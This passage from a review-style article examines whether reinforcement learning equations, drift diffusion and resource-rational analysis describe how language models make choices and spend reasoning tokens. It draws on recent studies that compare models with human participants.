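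On the first trial, the models almost always chose X, the planet that the prompt named first. Their later choices depended on early luck, and most runs settled on one planet. At temperature 0, between 90% and 97% of the runs chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

Averaging across runs almost completely hides how one-sided the individual runs were. At temperature 1 with one of the sampling settings, DeepSeek chose X in 50% of trials, and people in an earlier experiment chose the first option in 49%. But the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek, compared with 18 between people. DeepSeek's even split came from combining runs in which it chose X almost every time with runs in which it chose Y almost every time.

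Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the standard equation and got low learning rates, from 0.09 to 0.22, with β almost exactly at its upper limit of 5. They interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice. But these values don't quite reproduce the models' behaviour. If a win counts as 1, a planet that produces a win a quarter of the time has an expected value of about 0.25, and an untried planet stays at 0. With a β of 5, the equation gives the familiar planet a 78% chance of being chosen, which would mean far more switching than the models showed. A term for repetition, like ρ, would describe the persistence more directly. Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest testing such a term, and acknowledge that the β at the limit could mean the equation is wrong.

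Sticking with one planet did not lower the models' expected reward here, because the planets were equally good. In a second condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, and at temperature 0 the models chose X in 95% to 98% of trials. But X was also the planet they tended to try first. A version with Y as the better planet would show whether the models can switch after starting with the worse one.

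### Human-like totals from the last payoff

Language models and people can also reach similar totals while responding differently to each event. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people over 100 trials. After each choice, the players saw the outcomes of both options. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1.

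People took the risky option 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. Language models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the record came as a chat or as a full summary in each prompt. Judging by these totals, the models seem to have the same bias, slightly more strongly. When the odds are stated, prospect theory predicts the opposite bias, with too much weight on the rare loss. Psychologists call this difference between stated odds and experience the description–experience gap, and Ge and colleagues' description–history gap is its counterpart in language models.

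Models of human reward learning don't describe language models, and the order of the choices shows why. Language models mostly avoided the risky option right after a 10-point loss, but returned to it one trial later. A player who always picks the option that paid more on the previous trial would take the risky option 90% of the time, because it pays more on 90% of trials. Across the four tasks in the study, that rule matched 78% to 91% of the language models' choices and 67% of people's. In a task where the two options never paid on the same trial, both language models followed the rule in every choice when they received the record of earlier trials as a chat.

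People, by contrast, were least cautious three trials after the rare loss, and then gradually became more cautious again. A surprise also made them more likely to switch, even to the option that had just lost. Among people who had just played safe, 58% moved to the risky option after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win. The standard learning equation cannot reproduce this, because in it a loss always lowers the expectation for the option that produced it. In this respect, the equation describes the two language models better than it describes people.

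The format of the record also affected how the model chose. In a task with frequent small losses and a rare large gain, GPT-4o mini mostly chose the last winning option when it was given a full summary. When it was given the record as a chat, 92% of its choices fitted a different rule, which is to repeat a choice after a gain and switch otherwise.

### One equation, several kinds of learner

The learning equation can fit such different behaviour because it covers many strategies. With α near 1 and a high β, it describes repeating the last winning choice. With a low α and a high β, it describes staying with an early favourite, and with β at 0 it describes choices that ignore past payoffs. A good fit to both people and a language model therefore shows only that past payoffs affect both in a way the equation can express. Any further description has to come from the parameter values, which are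 useful for prediction only if they stay similar when the task changes.

So far, the parameter values fitted to language models have not carried over from one experiment to another. The choices that Horowitz and Plonsky recorded imply an α close to 1, while Wang, Ward and Zhang estimated values below 0.35. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the language models tested or in the feedback, since only Horowitz and Plonsky showed the payoff of the option not taken. Zhang and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they tested the same language models in both of their experiments. The human φ changed little, from 1.08 to 0.88, while DeepSeek-R1's went from 3.61 to −2.46. Even if the negative value reflects a wrong assumption in the equation, using the first value to predict DeepSeek-R1's choices in the second experiment would have failed.

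The names of options can affect a model's choices as much as their payoffs do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three newer models three options with different average rewards and changed only the labels. When a farm's worst field was called "Productive Grassland" and its best "Arid Desert", OLMo-3.1-32B lost 97% of the points it could lose, compared with 47% when the labels were random strings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 15% with either set of labels in the farm task, but in a clothing task misleading labels raised its loss from 15% to 56%.

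Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all the rewards were negative. The standard equation can account for this if every expectation starts at zero, because a first payoff of 25 then makes the tried option look better than the rest, and a first payoff of −25 makes it look worse. Labels could enter the equation as different starting expectations. But an option the model never tries keeps its starting expectation, so a researcher would have to measure each label's effect before the equation could predict anything about that label.

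## Can drift diffusion describe how a language model decides?

Unlike prospect theory and the reward-learning equations, drift diffusion predicts response times as well as choices, so it can distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well. No published study appears to have fitted it to a language model's choices and response times together, mainly because researchers have not agreed on what a language model's response time is. Researchers have tested parts of the theory and found that language models that reason in writing can combine evidence much as it describes, but nobody has shown that these models stop once they have collected a set amount of evidence.

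### Accuracy and time from the same parameters

The running total of evidence starts at 0, between a boundary at +a for the better option and one at −a for the worse. The drift v is the total's average movement towards the better option per unit of time, and the noise s measures how much the movement varies around that average.

The model has two further parameters. The starting point can be closer to one boundary, which represents a bias towards that option. Non-decision time is the time spent on everything except weighing the options, such as reading the question and pressing a key, and the model adds it to the decision time.

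If the total starts in the middle, the model predicts:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. The table gives three examples with s set at 1.

| Drift v | Boundary a | P(correct) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.73 | 3.70 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

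Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 makes the chooser more accurate, but each decision takes almost four times as long. Doubling the drift instead gives the same accuracy in a quarter of that longer time.

The two choosers with an accuracy of 0.73 would look identical in a study that recorded only choices. The formula for accuracy is the logistic rule from the gambling studies. If the drift is k times the difference in value between the options, choice sensitivity β equals 2ak/s². A high β can therefore mean that the chooser gets clear evidence (a high k) or that it needs a lot of evidence before choosing (a high a), and only response times can show which.

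Even with response time data, researchers have to fix one parameter, and most fix the noise (s). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that evidence has no natural unit, so doubling the boundary separation (a), the drift rate (v) and the noise together changes neither the predicted choices nor the predicted response times.

The starting point can change accuracy a lot. In the top row of the table, starting halfway to the correct boundary would raise accuracy from 0.62 to 0.83, and starting halfway to the wrong one would lower it to 0.35. A shifted starting point could describe a language model's position bias. Unlike a constant added to the logistic rule, it would also predict that the bias is strongest in the fastest answers.

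People can choose where to put the boundary, and the extra accuracy from a wider one doesn't always justify the extra time. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses the reward rate, which is the probability of a correct answer divided by the average time per question, including the pause before the next one. With a drift of 0.25 and a pause of 10 time units, moving the boundary from 1 to 2 lowers the reward rate from about 5.7 to 5.3 correct answers per 100 time units.

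The basic model also predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, but human errors tend to be slower. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff accounted for this in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Trials with a low drift then take longer and produce more of the errors. Boundaries that close in over time also make errors slower, because late answers then need less evidence. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) shows that the boundary's shape determines whether early or late decisions are more accurate.

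### Gambles on which the model fails for people

Psychologists first used drift diffusion for memory and perception, and it does less well with some choices between gambles. In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) tested a version in which prospect theory sets the drift, so that a larger difference in value makes evidence accumulate faster. They fitted it to 14 public datasets containing 199,157 choices by 1,388 people.

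Drift diffusion predicts that people choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. The datasets varied considerably in how well they fit this prediction. The fit was rather poor when people accepted or rejected a gamble or chose between two simple lotteries, but satisfactory when they chose between two lotteries with more than one non-zero outcome.

Many studies of language models use question formats on which drift diffusion fit people poorly. A choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500, for example, involves a very simple lottery, and a third of Marks and Vollberg's questions asked whether to take a gamble or get nothing. If drift diffusion failed to predict a language model's response times on such questions, that would not show that language models differ from people. A study testing whether drift diffusion transfers to language models should use lotteries with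 several prizes.

Adding response times made little difference to the estimated preferences. Hellmann and Pachur found that prospect theory parameters fitted to choices and response times together agreed well with those fitted to choices alone (0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), even in datasets where the model described the times badly. A researcher who only wants to forecast choices may therefore lose little by leaving out response times. Response times matter more for the claim that the cognitive model describes the process behind a choice.

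### What could serve as a clock?

The number of seconds a language model takes to answer depends more on the computer hardware than on the effort a problem takes. For this reason, according to MIT, the researcher Andrea de Varda counted tokens when comparing reasoning models with people. Layers of the network or repeated samples of the answer could also be used in place of seconds. The table compares all three measures with the assumptions of drift diffusion.

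| Assumption | Reasoning tokens | Layers | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step brings fresh noise | Partly, since sampling is random but each token depends on earlier ones | No, the same prompt gives the same values | Yes, if each sample starts from the same prompt |
| Steps are interchangeable | No | No | Yes |
| The process stops at a boundary | It stops by itself, but by an unknown rule | No, every layer always runs | Yes, but the researcher sets the boundary |

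### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens look most like thinking time, because a reasoning model generates more of them for some questions than for others, and its own output determines when it stops. Reasoning traces also tend to be longer for problems that take people longer, although the highest correlation between trace length and human response time in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) was only 0.25.

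Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how a model's preferred answer changes as its reasoning trace grows. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B and gpt-oss-20b and 120b, then cut each trace off at every tenth of its length and forced an immediate answer. On 198 hard questions, the models' accuracy was 31% to 42% with no reasoning and 49% to 73% with the full trace. The probability of the model's eventual answer also rose as the trace grew, as it would if the trace were adding to a running total of evidence.

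By the end of the trace, the models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Drift diffusion with fixed boundaries predicts this, because the total evidence is equally far from the middle whichever boundary it reaches. A simpler explanation is that the model often writes its conclusion before the trace ends and then repeats it.

Ballon and colleagues also replaced the traces with other text of the same length. The table shows how each kind of text changed accuracy compared with no reasoning, across the five models and two sets of questions.

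| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

In drift diffusion, pieces of evidence add up to the same total in any order. Shuffling the tokens removed most of the benefit, so a single token is too small to count as a piece of evidence. A whole reasoning step might count as one, and shuffling steps would be a fairer test.

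The number of tokens may also depend mainly on something other than the strength of the evidence. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven small and medium-sized models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn. They then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. This task is close to ideal for drift diffusion because a model can solve it by tracking the difference between the two counts. The researchers strengthened the evidence by increasing the lead of the more common letter, for example from 21 against 19 to 24 against 16.

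When the models answered directly, they did about as badly as guessing and relied too much on the last few letters. They gave nearly equal weight to every letter when they reasoned first. In the reasoning traces Xue and colleagues inspected, the models typically went back through the letters and wrote out counts.

Traces were somewhat shorter when the evidence was stronger, as drift diffusion predicts. But their length depended much more on the number of letters to recount. In drift diffusion terms, most of those tokens are probably non-decision time, like the time a person takes to read a longer question. A researcher would have to separate the non-decision tokens from the rest before using token counts to estimate a boundary.

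Errors provide a further test. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed answers from people and six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. One task was to solve visual puzzles made of grids. On the same puzzle, the models' failed reasoning traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones, while people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones.

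The basic drift diffusion model predicts no difference in either case. A version with varying drift could account for the language models' slow errors, but parameters fitted to people would then predict a difference in the wrong direction. The comparison is limited because each language model tried each puzzle only once, so the result compares different models on a puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. The answers were also whole grids, whereas standard drift diffusion covers choices between two options. When Wang analysed the language models on their own in a separate task on relations between objects, successful traces were longer than unsuccessful ones, though each model had made only five to eight errors.

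Failed traces in that second task also repeated more of their own wording. Repetition adds tokens without necessarily adding evidence, so a thousand tokens may represent much more progress in one trace than in another.

### Layers of the network

A language model that answers with a single token writes no reasoning tokens to count, but it still computes the answer in stages. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) converted the output of every layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They studied 18 language models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 405B, and two vision models.

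The researchers define "time to decision" as the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end. A second measure, "change of mind", is how strongly the network favours a wrong answer before it recovers. They compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. For example, Chicago is a tempting answer for the capital of Illinois because it is far better known than Springfield, the actual capital. Few people would mistake Marseilles for the capital of France.

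The models generally reached a decision later on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Change of mind was also greater on these questions, except in tasks on gender stereotypes and logical arguments. On the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one in its later layers. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout.

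Basic drift diffusion has trouble explaining this kind of reversal. A single run can cross the midpoint between the options, but the average total always moves steadily towards the better one. The drift would have to change sign partway through to describe OLMo-2 13B. Psychologists sometimes describe such conflicts in people as a quick intuitive response followed by a slower correction, which seems closer to what happened here.

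Information from the layers does help predict human behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that measures of how the prediction develops across the layers improved forecasts of people's accuracy, response times and other signs of effort, compared with measures from the final layer alone. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that, in ten language models, the depth at which the prediction of a word settles helps predict how long people spend reading it.

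These results show that some inputs are hard for both people and language models, but they don't show that language models have the stopping rule that drift diffusion needs. The network always runs every layer, and the researcher identifies the time to decision afterwards. The same prompt also gives essentially the same values every time, so a single question has no spread of response times to fit. Researchers could only fit drift diffusion to differences between questions, and would have to treat those differences as noise.

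A measure of decision time can also combine tokens and layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens in a trace whose predictions settle only in the deeper layers. This share was more strongly related to accuracy than trace length was. If the result holds widely, counting all tokens equally would be a poor measure of decision time, even for models that reason at length.

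### Repeated samples

Repeated sampling fits the assumptions of drift diffusion best. Suppose a language model picks A over B 60% of the time at a given temperature. A researcher asks the question afresh each time, counts each answer as a vote, and stops when one option is three votes ahead. The votes are independent and have the same chance of favouring A, and the lead is a running total with boundaries at +3 and −3. This is essentially the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. Psychologists later developed drift diffusion from it.

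If A is the correct answer, the procedure chooses it 77% of the time and needs about eight votes on average. Requiring a lead of five votes raises the accuracy to 88% but takes about 19 votes. If the language model favours the wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the procedure wrong more often.

For single-token answers, asking a model repeatedly until one option leads by three votes gives exactly the same choice probabilities as asking once at a third of the temperature. A researcher who saw only the choices could not tell the two procedures apart, although the first takes eight times as many answers.

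But this describes a voting procedure built around the language model. The researcher chose the boundary, so its fitted value doesn't measure how much evidence the language model requires. The clock would be useful for specifying a product that samples until its answers agree, but most studies that fit drift diffusion take a fixed number of answers.

### The nearest thing to a fit

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses both a language model's answers and its trace length. It gives each language model an ability and a speed, and estimates how the two are related, to rank language models more precisely with fewer questions. Its equations do not include a running total of evidence or a boundary, so a good fit would not support drift diffusion.

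The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues. Their task has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one favours red. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round. Players earn nothing for the colours themselves, so pressing a button only provides information.

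Forty-six people each completed 100 games. The researchers also tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and GLM-4.5, were released in 2025.

A red result makes a button 1.8 times as likely to be the right one, relative to the others, and a green result makes it a fifth as likely. On a log scale these multiplications become additions, so the evidence is a running total that one green result lowers almost three times as much as one red result raises it. With two options, this kind of updating is a special case of drift diffusion.

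Guiomar and colleagues then add a memory parameter that lets the total depart from the ideal. At 0, every result counts equally. At 0.2, a result from five rounds before the latest counts 37% as much as the latest one. At −0.2, earlier results count more, so a result from round six counts 37% as much as the first. Other parameters describe how decisively the player acts on the total, any preference for particular buttons, the tendency to repeat a press, and how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

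The fitted equation predicted held-out choices better than a simple baseline for all 38 agents (36 combinations of language model and reasoning effort, the pooled human players, and an ideal player). The baseline used only how often each agent picked each button, so it was not hard to beat. Some of the improvement may come from the terms for repetition and unavailable buttons rather than the running total. A stronger test would compare the full equation with a version that keeps those terms but ignores the colours.

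One game played by gpt-oss-20b shows what the memory parameter captures. After 15 rounds, button C had shown five reds and two greens, and A had shown three reds and one green. By the ideal calculation, A had a 44% chance of being the right button and C had a 29% chance. At low effort, the model's short reasoning mentioned only that C had shown red twice, which matched the first two rounds, and the model answered C. At high effort, it listed every round, counted the colours and answered A. The fitted memory parameter was negative at low effort and close to 0 at high effort.

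The good fit at high effort doesn't mean the model followed the equation's steps. In its trace, the model compared the share of reds, 75% for A against 71% for C, whereas the equation adds up evidence. The two methods agree in this game but not in every game. For example, a button with one red in one press has a 100% share of reds, but a button with nine reds in ten presses is about 22 times as likely to be the right one. Games where the methods disagree would show which one a language model uses.

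The activity inside gpt-oss-20b gives some further support. In the same game at high effort, it moved from a pattern associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A, at about the time the evidence shifted from favoring C to favoring A. At low effort, it stayed near the pattern for C. This evidence comes from a single game, and the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether that would change the answer.

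### Opposite weaknesses in people and reasoning models

The four-button task also separates losses due to poor sampling from losses due to poor inference. Guiomar and colleagues kept each player's results but had an ideal calculator give the final answer. The sampling loss is the gap between that score and the ideal player's 68%. The inference loss is the further drop when the player gives its own answer.

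| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Eight models at high reasoning effort, average | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

People and reasoning models do about equally well, but people choose more informative buttons, while reasoning models draw better conclusions from what they find. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort. The Centaur models were trained on human choices but performed near chance, so that training did not produce the human pattern either.

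Raising the reasoning effort cut the inference loss by 10.9 points on average and the sampling loss by only 3.0. The memory parameter moved closer to 0, and final answers followed the evidence more decisively. The memory parameter is hard to identify for models that choose almost at random, because their choices barely depend on the weighted total of the evidence, so changing the weights barely changes their behavior.

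These results also make it harder to use token count as a measure of decision time. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each sampling round and about 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet its sampling improved much less than its final answers. If every token brought similar evidence, the decisions with more tokens should have improved more. Drift diffusion could still fit these results if choosing what to sample is a harder problem with a lower drift, but it would then need a separate drift for each kind of decision.

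More importantly, the task tests only half of drift diffusion. Guiomar and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance, so their equation describes how a player adds up evidence but not when the player has enough to decide. Testing the other half requires a task in which the language model chooses when to stop gathering evidence.

Xue and colleagues came close to this in a second experiment with letters, in which the models could wait for the next letter or answer early. The number of letters seen would be a good measure of decision time, because each letter is a separate piece of evidence whose strength the researcher controls. But the models played ten games in one conversation without written reasoning, and they became more confident and less accurate over the games. The researchers did not fit a decision boundary to the results.

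A cleaner experiment would use a fresh conversation for each game, allow reasoning, and impose a small penalty per letter, since an agent has no reason to stop early if waiting carries no penalty. Suppose a language model always answers when one letter has appeared three more times than the other. If 60% of the letters in a long sequence favour the correct answer, the model should be right 77% of the time, after about 8.1 letters on average. At 70%, with the same boundary, it should be right 93% of the time, after about 6.4 letters. A language model that waited for eight letters in both cases would be following a deadline, and drift diffusion would not describe how it stops.

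## Do language models spend computation as resource-rational analysis predicts?

A drift diffusion model has a boundary at which the chooser stops, but no rule for where that boundary ought to be. Resource-rational analysis supplies one, predicting that a chooser will stop thinking when the next step is likely to gain less than the resources it uses are worth. Reasoning models tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer. It is much less clear that they weigh the likely gain against the resources used, because most of the experiments never changed how much those resources were worth.

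### When the next token stops paying

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the principle of resource rationality in 2020. As Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) restate it in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, an agent should maximise its expected utility minus the cost of computation.

Suppose a model is answering a question with two options, and its chance of being right after n reasoning tokens is:

accuracy(n) = 1 − 0.5 × e^(−n/1000)

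Suppose a language model is right half the time when it guesses without reasoning, and its accuracy after n tokens of reasoning is 1 − 0.5e^(−n/1000), so each token helps a little less than the one before. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, the net value of writing n tokens is accuracy(n) − 0.0001n. The next token adds about 0.0005e^(−n/1000) to the accuracy, and this gain falls to 0.0001 at n = 1000 × ln 5, or about 1,609 tokens. Net value peaks there at 0.74, with an accuracy of 90%. Continuing to 3,000 tokens would raise the accuracy to 97.5% but lower the net value to 0.68.

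If the cost per token doubles, the optimal number of tokens falls to about 916 and accuracy falls to 80%. If the value of a correct answer doubles instead, the optimum rises to about 2,303 tokens. If tokens are free, there is no optimum, because one more token always raises accuracy.

Replacing the 1000 in the equation with a larger number, d, makes the problem harder, because accuracy then rises more slowly.

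| Difficulty d | Best length at 0.0001 per token | Accuracy at that length | Best length at 0.0002 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,151 | 95% | 805 |
| 1,000 | 1,609 | 90% | 916 |
| 2,000 | 1,833 | 80% | 446 |
| 4,000 | 893 | 60% | 0 |

Resource-rational analysis predicts longer traces on harder problems, but only up to the point where a problem is no longer worth the effort. Beyond that point, traces should get shorter as the solver gives up. On Wang's grid puzzles, people seemed to give up more readily than reasoning models.

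The example also shows that a single trace length cannot test the theory. Whether a model stops at 1,609 tokens or at 400, a researcher can always find a cost of computation that makes that length optimal. Testing the theory requires measuring the accuracy curve and then changing the cost or the value of a correct answer.

### Who pays for the tokens?

The user, not the model, pays for a language model's tokens and waits for them, so the model will economise only if its training or prompt makes it do so. Many providers let users partly control how many tokens the model uses through an effort setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifts its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. The higher setting is worth choosing if the extra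 tokens cost less than 9.2% of the value of a correct answer.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that raising a model's reasoning effort often adds thinking costs but improves accuracy only slightly. When GPT-5.5 moved from high to extra-high effort on hard science questions, hidden reasoning rose from 76.7% to 85.5% of its generated-token cost. If its final answers stayed the same length, it did about 1.8 times as much reasoning.

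In these cases the user does the resource-rational calculation. Whether the model does one too depends on how it divides its tokens between problems at a fixed setting, and there is some evidence that models waste tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a model from the DeepSeek-R1 series on formal proofs. With full written reasoning, the model solved 34.8% of one set of problems. When it skipped the reasoning and tried several short answers, it solved 36.4% with about a quarter of the tokens. But this method needs a program that can check proofs, so a model answering once on its own could not have used it.

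The fact that a model stops reasoning doesn't show that it is saving computation either. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, sampled many answers from models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o and compared the accuracy of short, medium and long ones. For each model and task, accuracy peaked at some length and was lower for longer answers. If long traces cause errors, even an agent with no need to save tokens should stop at some point. But errors may instead cause long traces, because a model that has made a mistake tends to backtrack.

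Lee and colleagues then varied two kinds of difficulty: the number of steps in a task and the number of states to keep track of. For example, to find whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of 1s, you go through it one digit at a time and remember only whether the count so far is even or odd. This task has as many steps as there are digits, but only two states. Across 11 models, the best reasoning length correlated on average at 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states. Models seem to use reasoning tokens largely to write down successive steps. A measure of how much computation a task requires from a language model should therefore count steps, because "difficulty" in general is too vague to predict length.

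### Three thousand puzzles

Hu, Roshan and Varma make the most direct claim that language models are resource-rational. Each of their puzzles has 3 to 16 variables and a series of trials. In each trial, every variable is either on or off, and there is an outcome. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a stated rule, and the model has to find which two. They used ten rules, with 300 puzzles for each.

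A solver can check one pair of variables at a time against the trials, or it can take one trial at a time and cross out every pair that the trial contradicts. To eliminate pairs, the solver must keep track of all the surviving ones, while testing pairs requires it to remember only one at a time.

The researchers gave the puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Another language model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, classified the strategy in each response and agreed with human labels on 86% of 100 test examples. The models mostly tested pairs when there were very few variables and switched to elimination as the number grew.

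The exceptions were XOR rules, where the outcome is on if exactly one of the two variables is on, and XNOR rules, where it is on if both or neither are. On these, the DeepSeek models moved towards elimination less than on other rules, and the Qwen models hardly used it. Hu, Roshan and Varma argue that elimination isn't worthwhile here because each trial rules out few possibilities. They conclude that resource rationality emerges from letting models reason at length, without any reward for saving computation.

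They did not calculate which strategy took less computation, but a rough count is possible. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs. Suppose half of the variables are on in a given trial. If the outcome is on only when both variables in the pair are on, a positive outcome rules out all eight variables that were off, so checking 16 variables removes 92 pairs. Under an XOR rule, each trial rules out about half of the pairs but no single variable, so the solver has to work out which pairs to remove. Checking every remaining pair after each trial takes about 240 checks (120, then 60, then 30 and so on). Testing one pair at a time across trials takes about 120, plus a few to confirm the answer, because the right pair comes up halfway through on average and a wrong one fails after about two trials.

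By this count, it made sense for the models to treat XOR differently, though not quite for the reason Hu, Roshan and Varma give. An XOR trial removes more pairs on average than a trial under the both-on rule, but XOR offers no shortcut for removing many pairs at once.

DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths also suggest that it limits computation to some extent. They grew roughly linearly with the number of variables, although the number of pairs grows much faster, from 3 to 120.

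The conclusion still goes well beyond the evidence. Nobody penalized the models for using tokens, limited the length of their output or changed the value of a correct answer. A model that had learned from its training data that people solve big logic puzzles by elimination could produce the same switch. Such a model would keep using elimination even if each token carried a large penalty, whereas a resource-rational model might guess.

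The switch is also hard to predict for any one puzzle. The best equation, which used the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, had a pseudo-R² of 0.160, compared with 0.147 for the number of pairs alone. In this equation, additional trials made elimination slightly less likely. Hu, Roshan and Varma's explanation is that each observation is less valuable when there are many, which is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also acknowledge that long traces may reflect the limits of what a model can keep track of rather than how it allocates resources.

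The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes an analysis of more than 170,000 traces from open models, which relied heavily on simple default strategies when tasks got harder. In the puzzles, by contrast, the models moved to the more demanding strategy. The tasks may explain the difference, since a puzzle with a stated rule and a complete table of trials makes it easy to recognise elimination as an option.

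### Token counts and human response times

A larger debate is about whether reasoning models use more computation on the problems that take people more effort. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) started it with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They compared the number of reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the time people took on the same problems, in seven tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms and intuitive judgements about causes. The correlation within a task was 0.57 on average, and the correlation between the tasks' average token counts and average times was 0.97.

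The first figure means that token counts account for very roughly a third of the differences in response time between problems of the same kind. The second figure is more striking but is based on only seven data points.

Neither figure tests resource rationality directly, because two systems can slow down on the same problems even if neither weighs the benefit of thinking against the computation it takes. Adding three numbers, for example, takes more steps than adding two under almost any procedure. The correlation would be better evidence if it held across problems that take the same number of steps and differ only in how much thinking helps.

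Three critical letters followed in the same journal in 2026. In one, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces through its effort setting and also removed the traces. Accuracy barely changed in five of their six tasks. On 12 addition problems, the model wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the model reproduces a pattern from its training data, in which harder problems come with longer worked answers.

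This result is a bigger problem for resource rationality than for the correlation between trace length and human response times. If accuracy is the same with and without a trace, any penalty on tokens makes zero the best number to write. On those five tasks, gpt-oss-120b wrote tokens that barely improved its accuracy. The correlation could still hold, but trace length would not result from weighing accuracy against tokens on each problem.

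The other two letters concern what a correlation can show. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) recounts that Marin Dujmović used the example of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without representing the underlying computation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) lends this some support. It found that models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces.

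De Varda and colleagues replied to each letter. They accept that the correlation is not evidence of shared mechanisms, and claim only that people and models divide their effort in similar ways. They argue that the length of a trace can track how much thinking a problem takes even if the trace is unfaithful. They also say that traces are linked to accuracy and capture what makes problems complex.

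The first two replies are convincing, because a prediction about length can be correct without a shared mechanism or a faithful trace. The third is harder to reconcile with the flat accuracy that Vankov and colleagues found, at least for gpt-oss-120b.

### Turning the effort up and copying the traces

Hu and Wang then tested whether the correspondence depends on reasoning effort by running gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. Within tasks, the correlations with human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the effort setting. The correlation between task averages was about 0.89 at all three settings.

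Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how these models allocate tokens and that the effort setting acts only as a ceiling. But the setting barely changed the traces. In arithmetic, the models wrote practically the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. Nearly identical traces have nearly identical correlations with anything else, so the experiment can't show what would happen if effort really changed. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors were 0.41 to 0.43, and a value below a third would count as moderate evidence of no effect.

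For some other models, the effort setting clearly does more than cap reasoning. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) estimates that in one choice task, GPT-5's reasoning cost rose almost 30-fold from minimal to low effort and more than 100-fold from minimal to medium. The same experiment gives a hint of how a model responds to a chance to save effort. A preselected default lets a busy person skip comparing the options, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost was about three times as high with a default as without one, possibly because it also evaluated the default.

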